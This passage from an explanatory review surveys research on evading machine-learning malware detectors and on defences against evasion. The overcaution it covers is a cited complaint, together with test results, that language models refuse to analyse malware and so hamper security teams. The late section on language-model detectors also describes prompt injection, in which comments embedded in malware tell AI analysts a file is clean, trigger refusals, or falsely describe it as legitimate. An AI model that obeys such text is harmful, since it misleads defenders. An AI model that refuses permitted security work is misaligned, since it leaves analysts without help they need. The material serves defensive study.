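where $F$ is the malware detector's loss, $g$ is the second detector's suspicion score and $\lambda$ sets how much suspicion counts. In an ordinary neural network, this search can get stuck on a minor peak and miss a worse evasion. PAD gives $g$ a convex form, like a bowl, so $-\lambda g$ is shaped like a dome. If $F$ is smooth enough and $\lambda$ large enough, the whole expression is dome-shaped too, and the search can climb towards a single peak. The resulting guarantee concerns how the training converges and does not certify the verdict on any particular app.

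PAD was trained on a mixture of attacks, and its reported accuracy was at least 83.45% under 27 attacks on one of its datasets. The exception was an attack that imitates ten or more harmless apps in turn and keeps whichever version evades detection. Accuracy on unaltered apps fell by less than 2.16 percentage points.

Jafari and Shameli-Sendi argue that earlier tests used attacks poorly suited to Android features. Attacks that follow gradients propose fractional changes, such as raising a feature from 0 to 0.6, but an app either contains a string or doesn't. Rounding these values crudely ruins many evasions that would otherwise succeed. With better rounding, the success rate of one existing attack against PAD rose from 8.25% to 36.82%. Their own attack, σ-binary, accounts throughout its search for the fact that each feature must be 0 or 1, and tries to change as few features as possible.

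The eight detectors were tested on 23,196 apps from 2011 to 2018, about half of them malware. The attacker had white-box access and knew about any second detector. The table gives attack success rates when the attacker could change up to 10 features, up to 50, or any number. Suspicious apps count as malware.

| Detector | Defence | False positive rate | 10 changes | 50 changes | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
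| DNN | None | 3.13% | 94.75% | 100% | 100% |
| KDE | Second detector | 5.53% | 93.07% | 100% | 100% |
| DLA | Second detector | 4.28% | 91.20% | 100% | 100% |
| DNN+ | Second detector | 6.22% | 97.45% | 100% | 100% |
| ICNN | Second detector | 10.63% | 94.75% | 100% | 100% |
| AT-rFGSM | Adversarial training | 6.45% | 51.35% | 92.01% | 99.45% |
| AT-MaxMA | Adversarial training on several attacks | 9.61% | 23.32% | 65.17% | 96.62% |
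| PAD | Both | 10.43% | 36.34% | 89.79% | 94.56% |

AT-MaxMA was the most robust against attackers who could make up to 50 changes. PAD did slightly better when there was no limit, but it still missed nearly 95% of the altered malware. Adversarial training therefore forced attackers to make more changes, but it didn't stop those who had no limit.

A second detector was almost useless without adversarial training. ICNN has the same two-part design as PAD but lacks that training, and ten changes were enough to evade it almost every time. Even attackers who didn't know about the second detector succeeded on 97.91% of malware against ICNN, compared with 3.32% against PAD. The training therefore made the second detector effective, but only against attackers who didn't know about it.

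The two most robust detectors also flagged about 10% of harmless apps, ten times the limit in the ELSA competition. Raising their thresholds would reduce false alarms but make evasion easier. The attack success rates may overstate the danger, because the σ-binary attack changes an app's features, and Jafari and Shameli-Sendi did not build the altered apps.

In *Fighting Fire with Fire*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) detect evasive samples by making small changes to each app's input that raise the malware detector's loss, and measuring how sharply it rises. The loss tends to rise more sharply for evasive samples than for ordinary apps. They report a defence effectiveness of 88.5% against AdvDroidZero and 90.7% against another attack, BagAmmo. But an attacker who knows about this check could look for evasive versions whose loss rises less sharply, much as σ-binary looks for changes that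 the second detector won't flag.

### Model, training samples or attacker

A rough comparison of McFadden and colleagues' results suggests that the choice of model made less difference than the training samples or the attacker's options. When all seven detectors were trained on REPLICANT's samples and attacked by REPLICANT, attack success ranged from 1.9% to 18.2%. Replacing the training samples with greedy ones raised attack success against the random forest from 1.9% to 77.4%. Giving the attacker the fragments held back from training raised average attack success from 8.7% to 91.3%.

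The choice of model still affects how much accuracy a detector loses in this training and how well the training protects it against a different attack. The greedy attack succeeded against HCC 51.2% of the time and against the random forest 3.7%, although both had trained on REPLICANT's samples.

Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, tested how far protection against each of two very different attacks extends to the other. Their Windows detector turns each file into an image, classifies it with a neural network, and learns from 500 newly labelled files each month. PGD, a white-box attack, slightly changes the image's pixels without producing a working program. MalGuise, a black-box attack, changes how the program's functions call one another while preserving what the program does.

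Before any training on evasive samples, the PGD attack succeeded every time and the MalGuise attack succeeded 13% of the time. Training against PGD cut its success rate to as little as 3.2% but gave no consistent protection against MalGuise. Training against MalGuise cut that attack's success rate to 5.1%, but PGD still succeeded every time. Training could also fail against a larger version of the same attack. The best detector trained on small pixel changes missed 70% of malware when the changes were four times as large, while one trained on the larger changes missed 9%.

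When Li, Akil and Bertino also trained the detector on MalGuise samples made from older malware, attack success fell only from 5.1% to 3.2%. Its detection rate for unaltered malware dropped by 32 to 44 percentage points, and each monthly update took more than 18 hours instead of about 15 minutes.

They conclude that robustness is a property of a "model-threat pairing", and comparing their results with EXE-Bench supports this. In their test, MalGuise evaded MalConv on more than 90% of the malware, so the image-based network looked far more robust than MalConv even before hardening. In EXE-Bench, where attackers could copy in megabytes of harmless content, an image classifier with the same basic architecture as that network was less robust than MalConv.

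## Studies of deployed and multi-stage systems

Antivirus products seldom rely on a single model. Most check a file against signatures, then apply static models, and run or emulate the program only if the result is still uncertain. Human analysts review some of the files that remain uncertain after that. Microsoft (2017) described its Defender antivirus as a series of layers ordered from fastest to slowest, with the first layers catching the vast majority of malware. Microsoft's more recent documentation describes small models on the customer's device that classify files within milliseconds, and a cloud service that uses larger models and a sandbox to examine files the device can't classify.

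EXE-Bench and most other experiments attack one model at a time, but real malware has to get past every stage of a product that examines it. Success rates against single models may therefore overstate the danger to products. They could also understate it if one weak stage lets a file skip the others.

### Research attacks tried on commercial products

The altered malware in *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* evaded EMBER's 2018 tree-based model more than 90% of the time. Košťál and Jureček also scanned altered files with VirusTotal, which then ran 70 antivirus engines. Most of the ten leading products they singled out resisted the attacks well, but a few did not, and some of the other engines were highly vulnerable. Attacks designed against EMBER were less effective against the products than attacks designed against other models.

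An earlier attack that Košťál and Jureček cite had the same problem. It got 53.84% of malware past EMBER but only 2.31% on average past commercial products, while random changes of the same kinds got 11.65% past the products. The attack had apparently learned quirks of EMBER that the products don't share.

This doesn't make the products robust. Another attack evaded two commercial products 92.63% and 98.52% of the time, according to the paper that introduced it, while an attack that copies sections of harmless programs into the malware evaded them only 17.33% and 14.93% of the time. As with single models, a product that stops most attempts using one attack can fail almost completely against another.

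### What each stage contributes

A verdict from VirusTotal doesn't show which stage of a product stopped a file, so researchers have built their own pipelines. *SLIFER* (Ponte, Trizna and colleagues, 2024) chains about 2,700 public signatures, MalConv, EMBER's trees and Nebula, and stops at the first alarm. Nebula is a transformer that classifies records of a program's behaviour, which come from an emulator that imitates Windows without running a full copy of it.

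An attack on EMBER's trees alone produced 388 altered files that evaded them. The full pipeline still caught 86% of these files. Without dynamic analysis it caught 76%, and without signatures 71%, so signatures, the oldest technique in the pipeline, contributed more than dynamic analysis.

Signatures helped partly by accident, because the attack copied in pieces of other programs, and some of these pieces, or the way the attack combined them, matched a signature that the original malware had not. Other signatures stopped matching when the files grew, because they apply only to files below a certain size to prevent false alarms.

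Dynamic analysis should have been immune to changes that don't affect behaviour, but the emulator was unreliable. Some programs received different scores when run twice, and others crashed the emulator. If the emulator fails and no stage has raised an alarm, SLIFER labels the file benign. Half of the altered files it missed were missed for this reason. Labelling such files as malware instead would have raised detection from 86% to 93%. But in a version of SLIFER with retuned thresholds, the same policy raised the false positive rate from about 5% to 40% on one dataset and from 6% to 27% on another.

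A pipeline can also take fewer resources to train, because later stages don't need to learn about files that earlier ones already recognise. Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Role of Rule-based Detection in AI Systems*, trained models only on files that no signature matched. Signatures combined with such a model resisted evasion better than a model trained on all files and used without signatures. But the signatures wrongly flagged almost 1% of harmless files, so adjusting the model's threshold could not bring the pipeline's false-positive rate below that.

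The comparison changed two things at once, because only one side had signatures. In the group's next study, every pipeline had the same signatures, and training on less data made the pipeline easier to evade.

### OBELISK and its 37 configurations

Ponte and colleagues published that study in September 2026. Their pipeline, OBELISK, has three stages: signatures, boosted trees on EMBER features, and Nebula with an emulator. They discarded every signature that raised a false alarm on the training data, which left 236.

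In the standard configuration, a file reaches the emulator unless a signature has already classified it or the trees flag it as malware. Nearly all harmless programs therefore go through the whole pipeline. Emulation takes about 8 seconds per file, compared with a quarter of a second for extracting EMBER's features. The average over all files is at least 4 seconds. Ponte and colleagues consider this too slow for many operators.

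The other 36 configurations save time by also letting the trees clear files. If $p$ is the trees' estimate of the probability that a file is malware, then

$$\text{verdict} = \begin{cases} \text{malicious} & \text{if } p \ge 1-\delta \\ \text{benign} & \text{if } p \le \delta \\ \text{decided by dynamic analysis} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A larger $\delta$ sends fewer files to the emulator. Ponte and colleagues tried twelve values, from 0.0001 to 0.037, with three ways of training the stages. The first trained both models on all the data. The second trained the trees only on files that the signatures had not classified. The third also restricted Nebula's training data to files that the trees had not classified confidently.

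The savings reduce accuracy on unaltered files only slightly. With the largest $\delta$, the third kind of pipeline trained Nebula on 3,373 behaviour records instead of 67,611 and took about a tenth of the standard configuration's time per file. It still caught about 96% of malware at a false positive rate of about 1%.

Ponte and colleagues measured robustness by altering 700 malicious files to simulate attackers with four levels of knowledge. They counted a file as evading the pipeline at a given level if any attack available at that level got it through. The last column shows how many attacks the signatures stopped in the standard configuration.

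| What the attacker knows | What the attacker practises on | Stopped by signatures |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the inside | A public EMBER model | About 75% |
| The signatures | The signatures and a public EMBER model | About 25% |
| The trees | The trees in the pipeline | About 75% |
| The signatures and the trees | Both | About 25% |

The signatures' share didn't change noticeably when the attacker learned the trees, but it fell by two-thirds when the attacker learned the signatures, because the attacker could then avoid adding content that matched them. Operators can't easily keep signatures secret, because many products store them on customers' machines, where an attacker can extract them. OBELISK's signatures all came from public collections, so they were "undisclosed" only in the sense that the simulated attacker didn't use them.

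The standard configuration was the most robust against almost every attacker. The fast pipelines did worse because their lower threshold lets an attacker avoid dynamic analysis by getting the trees' estimate down to $\delta$. In the fastest pipeline, the dynamic analysis model, Nebula, had trained on so few records that it stopped almost none of the attacks that had passed the first two stages.

Robustness was best at intermediate values of $\delta$, about 0.003 to 0.005. When $\delta$ is very small, the trees can flag a file by themselves only if their estimate is extremely close to 1, so even a file with an estimate of 0.99 goes on to the less accurate dynamic stage, which may clear it.

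### Why robustness doesn't add up across stages

Ponte and colleagues conclude that a pipeline's robustness is not the sum of its stages' robustness. To illustrate why with invented numbers, suppose the signatures miss 25% of altered malware. Of the files they miss, the trees flag 20%, give uncertain results for 40%, and classify the other 40% as harmless with high confidence. Dynamic analysis misses half of the malware it examines.

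The standard pipeline sends both of the last two groups to dynamic analysis, so it misses

$$0.25 \times 0.8 \times 0.5 = 10\%.$$

The pipeline with a shortcut clears one of those groups immediately and misses

$$0.25 \times (0.4 + 0.4 \times 0.5) = 15\%.$$

The two pipelines have equally good stages and differ only in the rule for passing files between them. If the attacker learns the signatures and they then miss 75%, the totals rise to 30% and 45%, although neither model has become worse.

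Even this calculation is too simple, because it assumes that dynamic analysis misses half of the files no matter how they got past the earlier stages. In SLIFER, a change made to fool one stage sometimes triggered another stage and sometimes disabled it. Testing each stage separately can't reveal these effects.

Attacks also slowed OBELISK down. The altered files were larger, which made feature extraction slower, and more of them reached the emulator. An attacker might use this slowdown to overload a service without evading detection. Ponte and colleagues leave that possibility to future work.

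Their results probably overstate OBELISK's robustness to a persistent attacker. The simulated attackers adjusted their files against the first two stages, then submitted the finished files to the whole pipeline. They didn't adjust any file after seeing the pipeline's verdict, because waiting for the emulator at every step would have taken too long. They also didn't try to disguise a program's behaviour. However, the experiment left out human review, which might catch files that every automatic stage misses.

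### The file-type model in Gmail

There is less evidence on real products, but one study had help from the vendor. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr et al., October 2025) examines how Gmail scans attachments. Nasr and colleagues all worked at Google or Google DeepMind when they did the research.

Gmail first compares an attachment with signatures. If nothing matches, it determines the file's type, such as PDF document or Windows program, and sends the file to a scanner that specialises in that type. Magika, a neural network, helps determine the type. Google says Magika routes files for Gmail, Drive and its Safe Browsing service, and processes hundreds of billions of files a week.

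Magika classifies files by type and doesn't detect malware, but its errors can let malware through. If it mistakes a malicious PDF for another type of file, the PDF scanner may never examine it. The attacker then only has to fool Magika, which is much easier than fooling the PDF scanner.

Google had published Magika's code and weights, and Gmail used the same version, so Nasr and colleagues could mount a white-box attack. They changed only bytes that a file could work without. In tests on seven common file formats, changing 13 bytes was enough to make Magika misidentify 90% of files, partly because Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of a file of any size.

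The 90% applies to Magika, not to Gmail. For the whole pipeline, Nasr and colleagues report a single demonstration, in which a malicious PDF reached a second account of their own. They chose a PDF that popular antivirus scanners did not detect, and also had to get it past Gmail's other file-type checks. This proves that malware can get through Gmail this way, but they did not estimate how much could.

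### A secret key as a defence

Nasr and colleagues then looked for a version of Magika that Google could use in Gmail while the public version stayed available. They assumed attackers would know the design and could train substitutes on similar data, but wouldn't have the private model's weights.

Retraining the model gave only limited protection. With ten changed bytes, an attack developed on one substitute model fooled the private model 35% of the time, compared with 90% when the attacker had the weights. But attackers who trained several substitutes and looked for changes that fooled all of them did almost as well as those who had the weights. Reading bytes from secret positions in the file also failed against attackers with enough substitutes, who succeeded more than 90% of the time. They could save work by sending test files to find out roughly which positions the model used.

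The defence that worked scrambles the bytes with a secret key before the model reads them. It uses AES, a standard encryption method that scrambles data over several rounds. Full encryption would turn a tiny difference between two files into a completely different block of data, leaving the model no patterns to learn, so Nasr and colleagues use only one round. This keeps some of the patterns and adds less than a microsecond per file. More rounds made the model much less accurate.

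Attackers don't know the key, so their substitute models learn from differently scrambled bytes. Even with 512 substitutes, an attacker had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. Google has put this defence into Gmail, so attackers can no longer assume that the public weights match the ones used there. Google still publishes a version of the model, and its *Announcing Magika 1.0* (2025) reports more than a million downloads a month.

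The figures of 13 bytes for 90% success and 50 bytes for 20% are not directly comparable, because only the first attacker had the model's weights. The comparison with the retrained model is fairer, and it also favours the secret key, because additional substitutes largely defeated retraining.

The number of bytes changed is a weak measure of an attacker's effort. In most common binary file formats, an attacker can make room for more than a thousand freely chosen bytes within the first 2,048 bytes of a file, and Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that a motivated attacker could change more than 50. With enough changes, even random bytes can cause errors. An attacker who obtains the key or can make many queries may also succeed. Nasr and colleagues wanted Magika to stop being the easiest part of the pipeline to attack, and did not aim to make it robust.

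### Cylance and Microsoft Defender

In July 2019, the security firm Skylight Cyber disclosed a weakness in CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product built around a neural network. Adding certain text to a malicious file could make the product classify it as harmless, because the model gave too much weight to features meant to recognise trusted software. CERT/CC's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a notice from a centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, puts the success rate at about 85% according to the reports and 50% according to Cylance's own tests. BlackBerry Cylance (2019) denied that this was a "universal bypass" and said it affected one anti-malware component in certain circumstances. Within three days, the company had corrected its cloud scoring. It also added checks for tampering, changed the model to detect when a few features dominated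 the score, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. CERT/CC expected that attackers could still manipulate the remaining features in similar ways, and advised developers to keep signatures and other traditional methods alongside machine learning.

Microsoft responded the same month with a post about its own defence. Without naming Cylance, it described an attack that adds text from a computer game to malware, and said that Defender's monotone models are key to stopping such attacks. By then Defender had three of these models in its cloud service, each intended for different attacks. Microsoft's later documentation still lists "adversary-hardened monotonic models" among Defender's components, so the company evidently kept using the idea after its first trial.

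The theorem that added content can't lower a monotone model's score applies to each of these models, but not automatically to Defender as a whole, because another model combines their scores with those of ordinary models. If an attacker adds harmless content to a file and the ordinary scores fall, the combining model may classify the file as harmless even though the monotone score stays high. The guarantee holds for Defender only if a monotone alarm is enough on its own to block a file, or if every part of the combination is monotone too. Microsoft's report that one monotone model blocks malware that no other model catches suggests that its alarm is sometimes enough.

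Microsoft also relies on keeping the models in its cloud. Attackers used to test new malware against antivirus software on their own computers until it went undetected. Against a cloud model, they must either skip this step or test where Microsoft can observe them and react. The post gives no attack success rate for Defender with or without its monotone models, so outsiders cannot tell how much protection those models add.

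### What outsiders can't measure

Vendors have a good reason for secrecy, because in OBELISK an attacker who knew only the signatures could remove most of the protection they gave. But secrecy also keeps outsiders from checking how robust a product is. Ponte and colleagues had to infer the usual design of commercial pipelines from short public descriptions, and OBELISK may differ from real products in important ways, such as how one stage passes files to the next. Public antivirus tests don't measure robustness to evasion either, because they report detection rates and false alarms on fixed collections of files, not on files altered to evade the product.

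An outside tester usually sees only whether the product blocked a file. Tom's Hardware reported in 2025 that a language model trained by a security tester produced malware that evaded Defender for Endpoint about 8% of the time. That figure doesn't show which stages examined the other 92%, or whether a different attacker could have evaded the product more often. The tested version may also differ from the one customers use. Košťál and Jureček warn that the engines on VirusTotal may run with different settings, for instance without dynamic analysis in the cloud.

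Human review adds another uncertainty. If an analyst sees the tester's first samples and writes a signature for them, the product will block later samples even though its models are no more robust. Microsoft advises customers who test Defender to run one test without human analysts, to measure the software alone, and a separate test with them. None of the studies above measured how many evasive files analysts catch.

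Testing with the vendor's cooperation, as in the Gmail study, avoids some of these problems. The attack worked on the real service, and the researchers published the design of the defence, keeping only the key and the private model secret. Other researchers can therefore train their own versions and attack them, but they can't repeat the original test on Gmail because Google replaced the vulnerable model before the paper came out.

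## Field reports on malware authors and on detectors built on language models

The attackers in the experiments above were researchers, and many knew the detector's weights or could query it hundreds of times. How much their results matter outside the laboratory depends on what malware authors do.

### Whether real attackers compute gradients

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argued in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that real attackers use simple tactics against machine-learning systems, and that practitioners have therefore given low priority to defences against sophisticated attacks. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, and found no incident that involved gradient calculations.

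Apruzzese and colleagues then obtained data from a security company's phishing detector, a deep-learning model that flags websites built to steal passwords. In July 2022, the detector gave uncertain results for some 9,000 phishing pages. Most of these differed from anything in its training data. In a small subset of the rest, they found tricks that had been known for decades and still worked.

They explain this by saying that attackers choose the method that works with the fewest resources. Researchers usually measure those resources by counting queries, which leaves out human labour. In a 2021 contest to evade phishing detectors, the winning team needed 320 queries but was the last to submit its solution, while the third-placed team used 608 and was the first to submit. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing.

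None of these cases concerns malware, where the closest equivalent is packing. Fetterman (2026), in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, lists packing among the conventional ways to hinder analysis, and it requires no knowledge of a detector's weights. Simple changes to malware can also work better than elaborate ones. In *Creating Valid Adversarial Examples of Malware* (2023), Kozák, Jureček and colleagues found that random changes got past commercial products more often than their attack trained on EMBER did.

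### What observers miss

One objection is that observers see only attacks that were caught or nearly caught. The phishing sample contained pages that the detector could not classify with confidence. The detector would have classified a page that fooled it completely as harmless with high confidence, so that page would not have been in the sample. On whether real attackers compute gradients, Apruzzese and colleagues concede that "we cannot prove it (yet)".

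Even when analysts catch an evasive file, they can seldom tell from it how its author chose the changes. In the toy example, the malware with four added libraries looks the same whether its author calculated the weights, guessed, or copied the libraries from a popular app.

Attackers who never compute a gradient can still search for evasions. The Gmail study, *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, points out that they could try random changes and keep the best ones. The malware authors in Microsoft's account were already searching in a similar way when they retested new versions on their own antivirus software.

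Later work hasn't settled the question. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which is about network intrusion detectors, repeats that there is no concrete evidence of real attackers using gradients, but it cites earlier work for this. *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2024) tested the MalGuise attack on five commercial antivirus products with 1,000 malware samples, and the attack succeeded more than 30% of the time against four of them. A sophisticated attack would evidently work on real products, but the test doesn't show that criminals use one.

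*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) concludes that many adversarial attacks are too unlikely, or too easy to handle by other means, to justify building a robust model. The paper allows for exceptions, and malware detection is plausibly one, because malware authors make money by defeating detectors and can often get a copy to test their malware against.

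### Twelve samples out of 405

In *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (McBroom, 2026), Unit 42, the research group of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, examined 405 malware samples that involve AI. Some only imitate an AI brand, some contain code written by a language model, and some use a model's output to determine their actions while they run. Only 12 appeared on computers protected by the company's endpoint product. The rest, about 97%, existed only in sandboxes and on VirusTotal. Most of the collection consisted of demonstrations, security tests and researchers' submissions.

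The count covers malware authors' use of AI as a tool, so it doesn't measure how often they evade learned detectors. It supports the more general point that public collections can make a new technique look far more common than it is.

McBroom also reports that the company's products blocked every attempt to deliver a sample to a customer. A vendor can check this only for files it has already identified. An altered version of one of the 405 files would no longer match the original's fingerprint, and if it evaded the product, it might leave no alarm to investigate. The 12 is therefore a minimum, and it covers only this company's customers. The company also has a commercial interest in reporting that its products work.

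### Why text in a file can influence a language model

Language models are the newest class of detector. *ALIBI* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2026) points to VirusTotal's Code Insight and Microsoft's Copilot in Defender, which use such models to explain suspicious files to analysts. A compiled program is usually too large for the model to read whole, so the tool gives it an extract containing readable text, imported functions and header details.

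The other model classes process a sentence inside a file only as bytes or as a feature. A language model receives the operator's instructions and the file's contents together, as text. ESET's September 2026 post *GuardBreaker* explains that today's models cannot reliably separate the two. A malware author can therefore put a sentence in the file that the model treats as an instruction, for example to report the file as clean. This is called prompt injection. Other text can trigger the model's safety training and make it refuse to continue.

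Such text can sit in a part of the file that never runs, so adding it need not change what the malware does. This is an additive attack, and language models have no monotone constraint to prevent added text from making them less likely to flag the file.

### Attempts found in real malware

ESET, a security firm, found a script that UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, used against a target in Ukraine. The group had put a request for help building a nuclear weapon in a comment, in an attempt to make an AI system refuse to analyse the script. The comment has no effect when the script runs, and the script installs a program that delivers further malware. ESET infers that the group expected the target to have an AI system among its defences.

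No product is publicly known to have failed because of this comment. BugsToday's *Russian Malware Is Trying to Attack Your AI Security Analyst* (2026), a post on an anonymous security blog, states this, and ESET describes only an attempt.

A small experiment gives some reason to doubt that the trick works on every model. Guzmán Lorenzo (2026), in *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, asked Claude Opus 4.6 to untangle harmless JavaScript that contained inactive text, including legal threats and references to weapons of mass destruction. In all seven tests, the model identified the text as irrelevant or as an attempted injection. But when the code contained readable functions that worked like malware, the model refused in all three runs. None of the tests involved detecting malware, and they covered only one model in any depth.

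Models may therefore refuse because of the malware itself, even if its author has not tried to trick them. Bianco (2026) complains in *The safety penalty* that increasingly restrictive commercial models already hamper security teams responding to attacks.

Cisco Talos, another security research group, has surveyed attempts to influence AI analysis through text embedded in malware. Fetterman describes 84 samples from four malware families, collected between January 2025 and July 2026. The earliest was a script that gives an attacker remote control of a computer, with a comment telling AI tools the file is harmless. Over the next 15 months, Talos found the same comment, word for word, in nine unrelated scripts by at least four actors. Copying a comment takes almost no effort, which fits the view that attackers prefer techniques that take little effort.

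In Talos's tests, the most effective of these techniques changed the result in the attacker's favour in about 35% of runs. This laboratory figure doesn't show how often any product failed in the field.

ESET also lists attempts in public software libraries, where attackers upload malicious packages for developers to install. Some packages contained fake system instructions or text meant to trigger a refusal. Another repeated a phrase tens of thousands of times, apparently to fill the model's context window (the amount of text it can process at once) before the model reached the malicious code.

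### When a scanner gives no verdict

BugsToday advises operators to escalate a file for further analysis after a refusal, and never to treat the refusal as approval. This advice is sound because an attacker could otherwise evade detection by stopping the analysis, which may be easier than changing its result. The SLIFER pipeline had the same weakness when its emulator failed.

But escalation can be expensive, as experience with oversized files shows. In *CASHEWS*, Noirot Ferrand, Adei and colleagues (2026) tested language-model scanners on 4,884 files, half of them malicious, from npm, a public library of JavaScript packages. They ran each of three models in two scanners, a simple one that prompts for one rating and a more elaborate one that reviews its own analysis.

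These six combinations missed 7.2% to 11.5% of the malicious files and wrongly flagged at most 0.5% of the harmless ones. Among the 512 largest files, they missed 28.3% to 40.4% of the malicious ones. Five of the six couldn't process about 30% of these large files, and Noirot Ferrand and colleagues counted unread files as benign because nobody could review them all by hand at the scale of npm.

Their figures allow a rough estimate of how many harmless files escalation would send to analysts. With the simple scanner, the model GPT-5.6 Luna left about 155 large files unread and missed about 58 malicious ones in total, so at least 97 of the unread files must have been harmless. Escalating every unread file would send analysts at least 28% of the harmless large files. In a real library, where malware is much rarer, nearly all unread files would be harmless.

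A better remedy is to make the files readable. The CASHEWS tool decodes hidden code, splits bundled files and shortens long strings before the model reads them. With it, the scanners could process at least 98.8% of the large files and missed 15.7% to 22.3% of the malicious ones. When applied to files of all sizes, it made some scanners worse, and the share of malware that one of them missed rose from 9.5% to 13.1%. The experiment used malware as its authors had published it, so it measures accuracy on real files but not resistance to an attacker who targets the scanner.

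### Text that misleads without giving orders

Fetterman advises defenders to keep their AI tools but build them to treat text inside a sample as evidence and never as an instruction. The embedded text has to be readable to affect the model, so defenders can also search for it and treat it as a warning sign.

Choi and colleagues tested an attack that this advice doesn't fully cover. They added a small section of text to malware, falsely describing the program as a legitimate security product and offering innocent explanations for its suspicious functions. The text contained no instructions, and it may still mislead a model that treats it purely as evidence.

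They started with 50 malicious Windows programs and kept the 35 that Gemini 2.5 Pro had labelled malicious before the change. They also tested 40 malicious Linux programs. The table gives the share of files that received each kind of verdict after the change:

| Model | Windows: "benign" | Windows: anything milder than "malicious" | Linux: "benign" | Linux: anything milder than "malicious" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
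| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.7% | 88.6% | 40.0% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 0% | 71.4% | 0% | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 42.9% | 0% | 7.5% |

Gemini labelled 30 of the 35 Windows files benign when the added text told a plausible lie, but none when the text ordered it to change its verdict. Resistance to such orders is therefore weak evidence that a model will resist a plausible lie.

The other two models never returned "benign", but they often returned "suspicious", which could lower a file's priority in an analyst's queue. The table probably overstates this effect on Windows files, because Choi and colleagues chose the 35 files by Gemini's original verdicts. A file that GPT-5.5 Pro had rated only "suspicious" from the start therefore also counts as downgraded.

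A warning in the operator's instructions helped, but not enough. It described all text in a file as controlled by the attacker and instructed the model to verify any claims the file made about itself. In a repeat of the test, Gemini labelled 29 of the 35 files benign without the warning and 15 with it. Choi and colleagues conclude that ordinary software should check such claims before they reach the model, for example by verifying a digital signature and reporting the result separately from the file's own text.

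The test set contained only malware, so the results don't show how many harmless programs a model would flag because of the warning. Choi and colleagues left the executable code unchanged but didn't run the altered files. Gemini 2.5 Pro is the oldest of the three models, and newer ones may be harder to mislead.

Windows Defender, a conventional antivirus program, detected 39 of the 50 original Windows files but missed 10 of those 39, about a quarter, after the alteration. Choi and colleagues attribute the misses to the altered file structure, since Defender doesn't interpret the story. Gemini lost most of its "malicious" verdicts on the same files, but the comparison is limited because the attack was designed to mislead language models.

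Few other controlled measurements exist. In *Digital Camouflage* (2025), which is presented as a study of malware detection, Böke and Torka tested three models on 40 functions labelled either secure or vulnerable (containing a flaw attackers could exploit). Disguising the code made the models less accurate. *A Systematic Study of Code Obfuscation Against LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (2025) found that disguising code can make models either worse or better at finding such flaws. Neither result shows how well a model recognises disguised malware. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) reports that no earlier study had systematically tested any kind of malicious-package detector against adversarial changes.

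## Surveys, benchmarks and official standards, and why no defence is agreed

Since 2020, several groups have surveyed research on evading malware detectors. They agree that attackers can evade most learned detectors and that known defences stop only some attacks. None of the surveys recommends one defence for general use, and neither do the official standards on AI security.

### What the surveys conclude

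Li and colleagues compared 23 defences for Windows programs, Android apps and PDF files, and found no "silver bullet" among them. They sorted the defences into eight groups, including adversarial training, limits on weights, features that are hard to change, and random choice among several classifiers.

The survey also follows some detectors through successive rounds of attack and defence. Researchers evaded PDFrate, a detector of malicious PDF files, with a genetic algorithm guided by the detector's scores. Defenders then limited the detector's answers to queries, but this failed against a search method that needs less feedback. The next defence relied on features that such attacks leave unchanged. Deep networks trained on one attack failed against a mixture of attacks, and those trained on a mixture still failed against other mixtures. The best Android defences in the survey, including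 monotone detectors, raised too many false alarms.

Researchers also disagree about why evasive samples exist. Li and colleagues list seven suggested causes, including drift, poor features, too little training data, and decision boundaries that are too straight or too sharply curved. Each would need a different remedy. If poor features are the cause, for example, collecting more data or smoothing the boundary will help little.

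Aryal, Gupta and Abdelsalam (2021), in *A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis*, reviewed attacks published between 2013 and 2021. They compared their work with 19 earlier surveys of machine-learning security, only two of which named malware as a subject. Their survey gives a defender little basis for choosing a defence, because it is about attacks and they propose future work on more practical and efficient ones.

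Ling, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection*, reviewed defences and found few designed specifically for Windows malware. Most worked against only one or a few attacks. Ling and colleagues called for certified defences and wrote that nobody had yet studied them for Windows malware. Yet Li and colleagues had already listed the monotone trees of Incer and colleagues as "verifiable learning", so the two surveys evidently differed even on which defences came with a guarantee. Several groups have since published certificates for Windows detectors, but most cover much smaller changes than attackers can make.

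The most successful defence in Ling and colleagues' survey, PEberus by Quiring and colleagues, combines several methods. It won the defenders' part of a Microsoft evasion competition in 2020. PEberus first checks a file for signs of tampering, such as an unusually large amount of appended data. It then takes a vote among existing detectors, including EMBER's trees, a monotone model and signatures. Finally, it compares the file with malware it has recently detected. It flags the file if any of these steps raises an alarm. The win suggests that defenders can gain by combining methods, but a single competition doesn't show which of the methods mattered.

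*Toward Robust Malware Detection*, a newer survey by Huynh, Huynh and Trinh (2026), still doesn't name a preferred defence. They write that deep networks need explicit hardening against evasion, and they list the robustness of language models as untested. Their main proposal is a common way to evaluate detectors.

### A shared test for image classifiers

Researchers who study image classifiers already have a common test. In 2020, Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that run without manual tuning. They applied it to more than 50 published models and, in almost every case, measured lower accuracy under attack than the models' makers had reported.

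RobustBench, a public leaderboard that Croce, Hein and others introduced a year later, ranks image classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. In its best-known category, an attacker may change each colour value of each pixel by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Everyone uses the same public images and the same limit, so readers can compare new defences with older ones. The leaderboard also accepts results from attacks tailored to a particular defence if they succeed more often than AutoAttack does.

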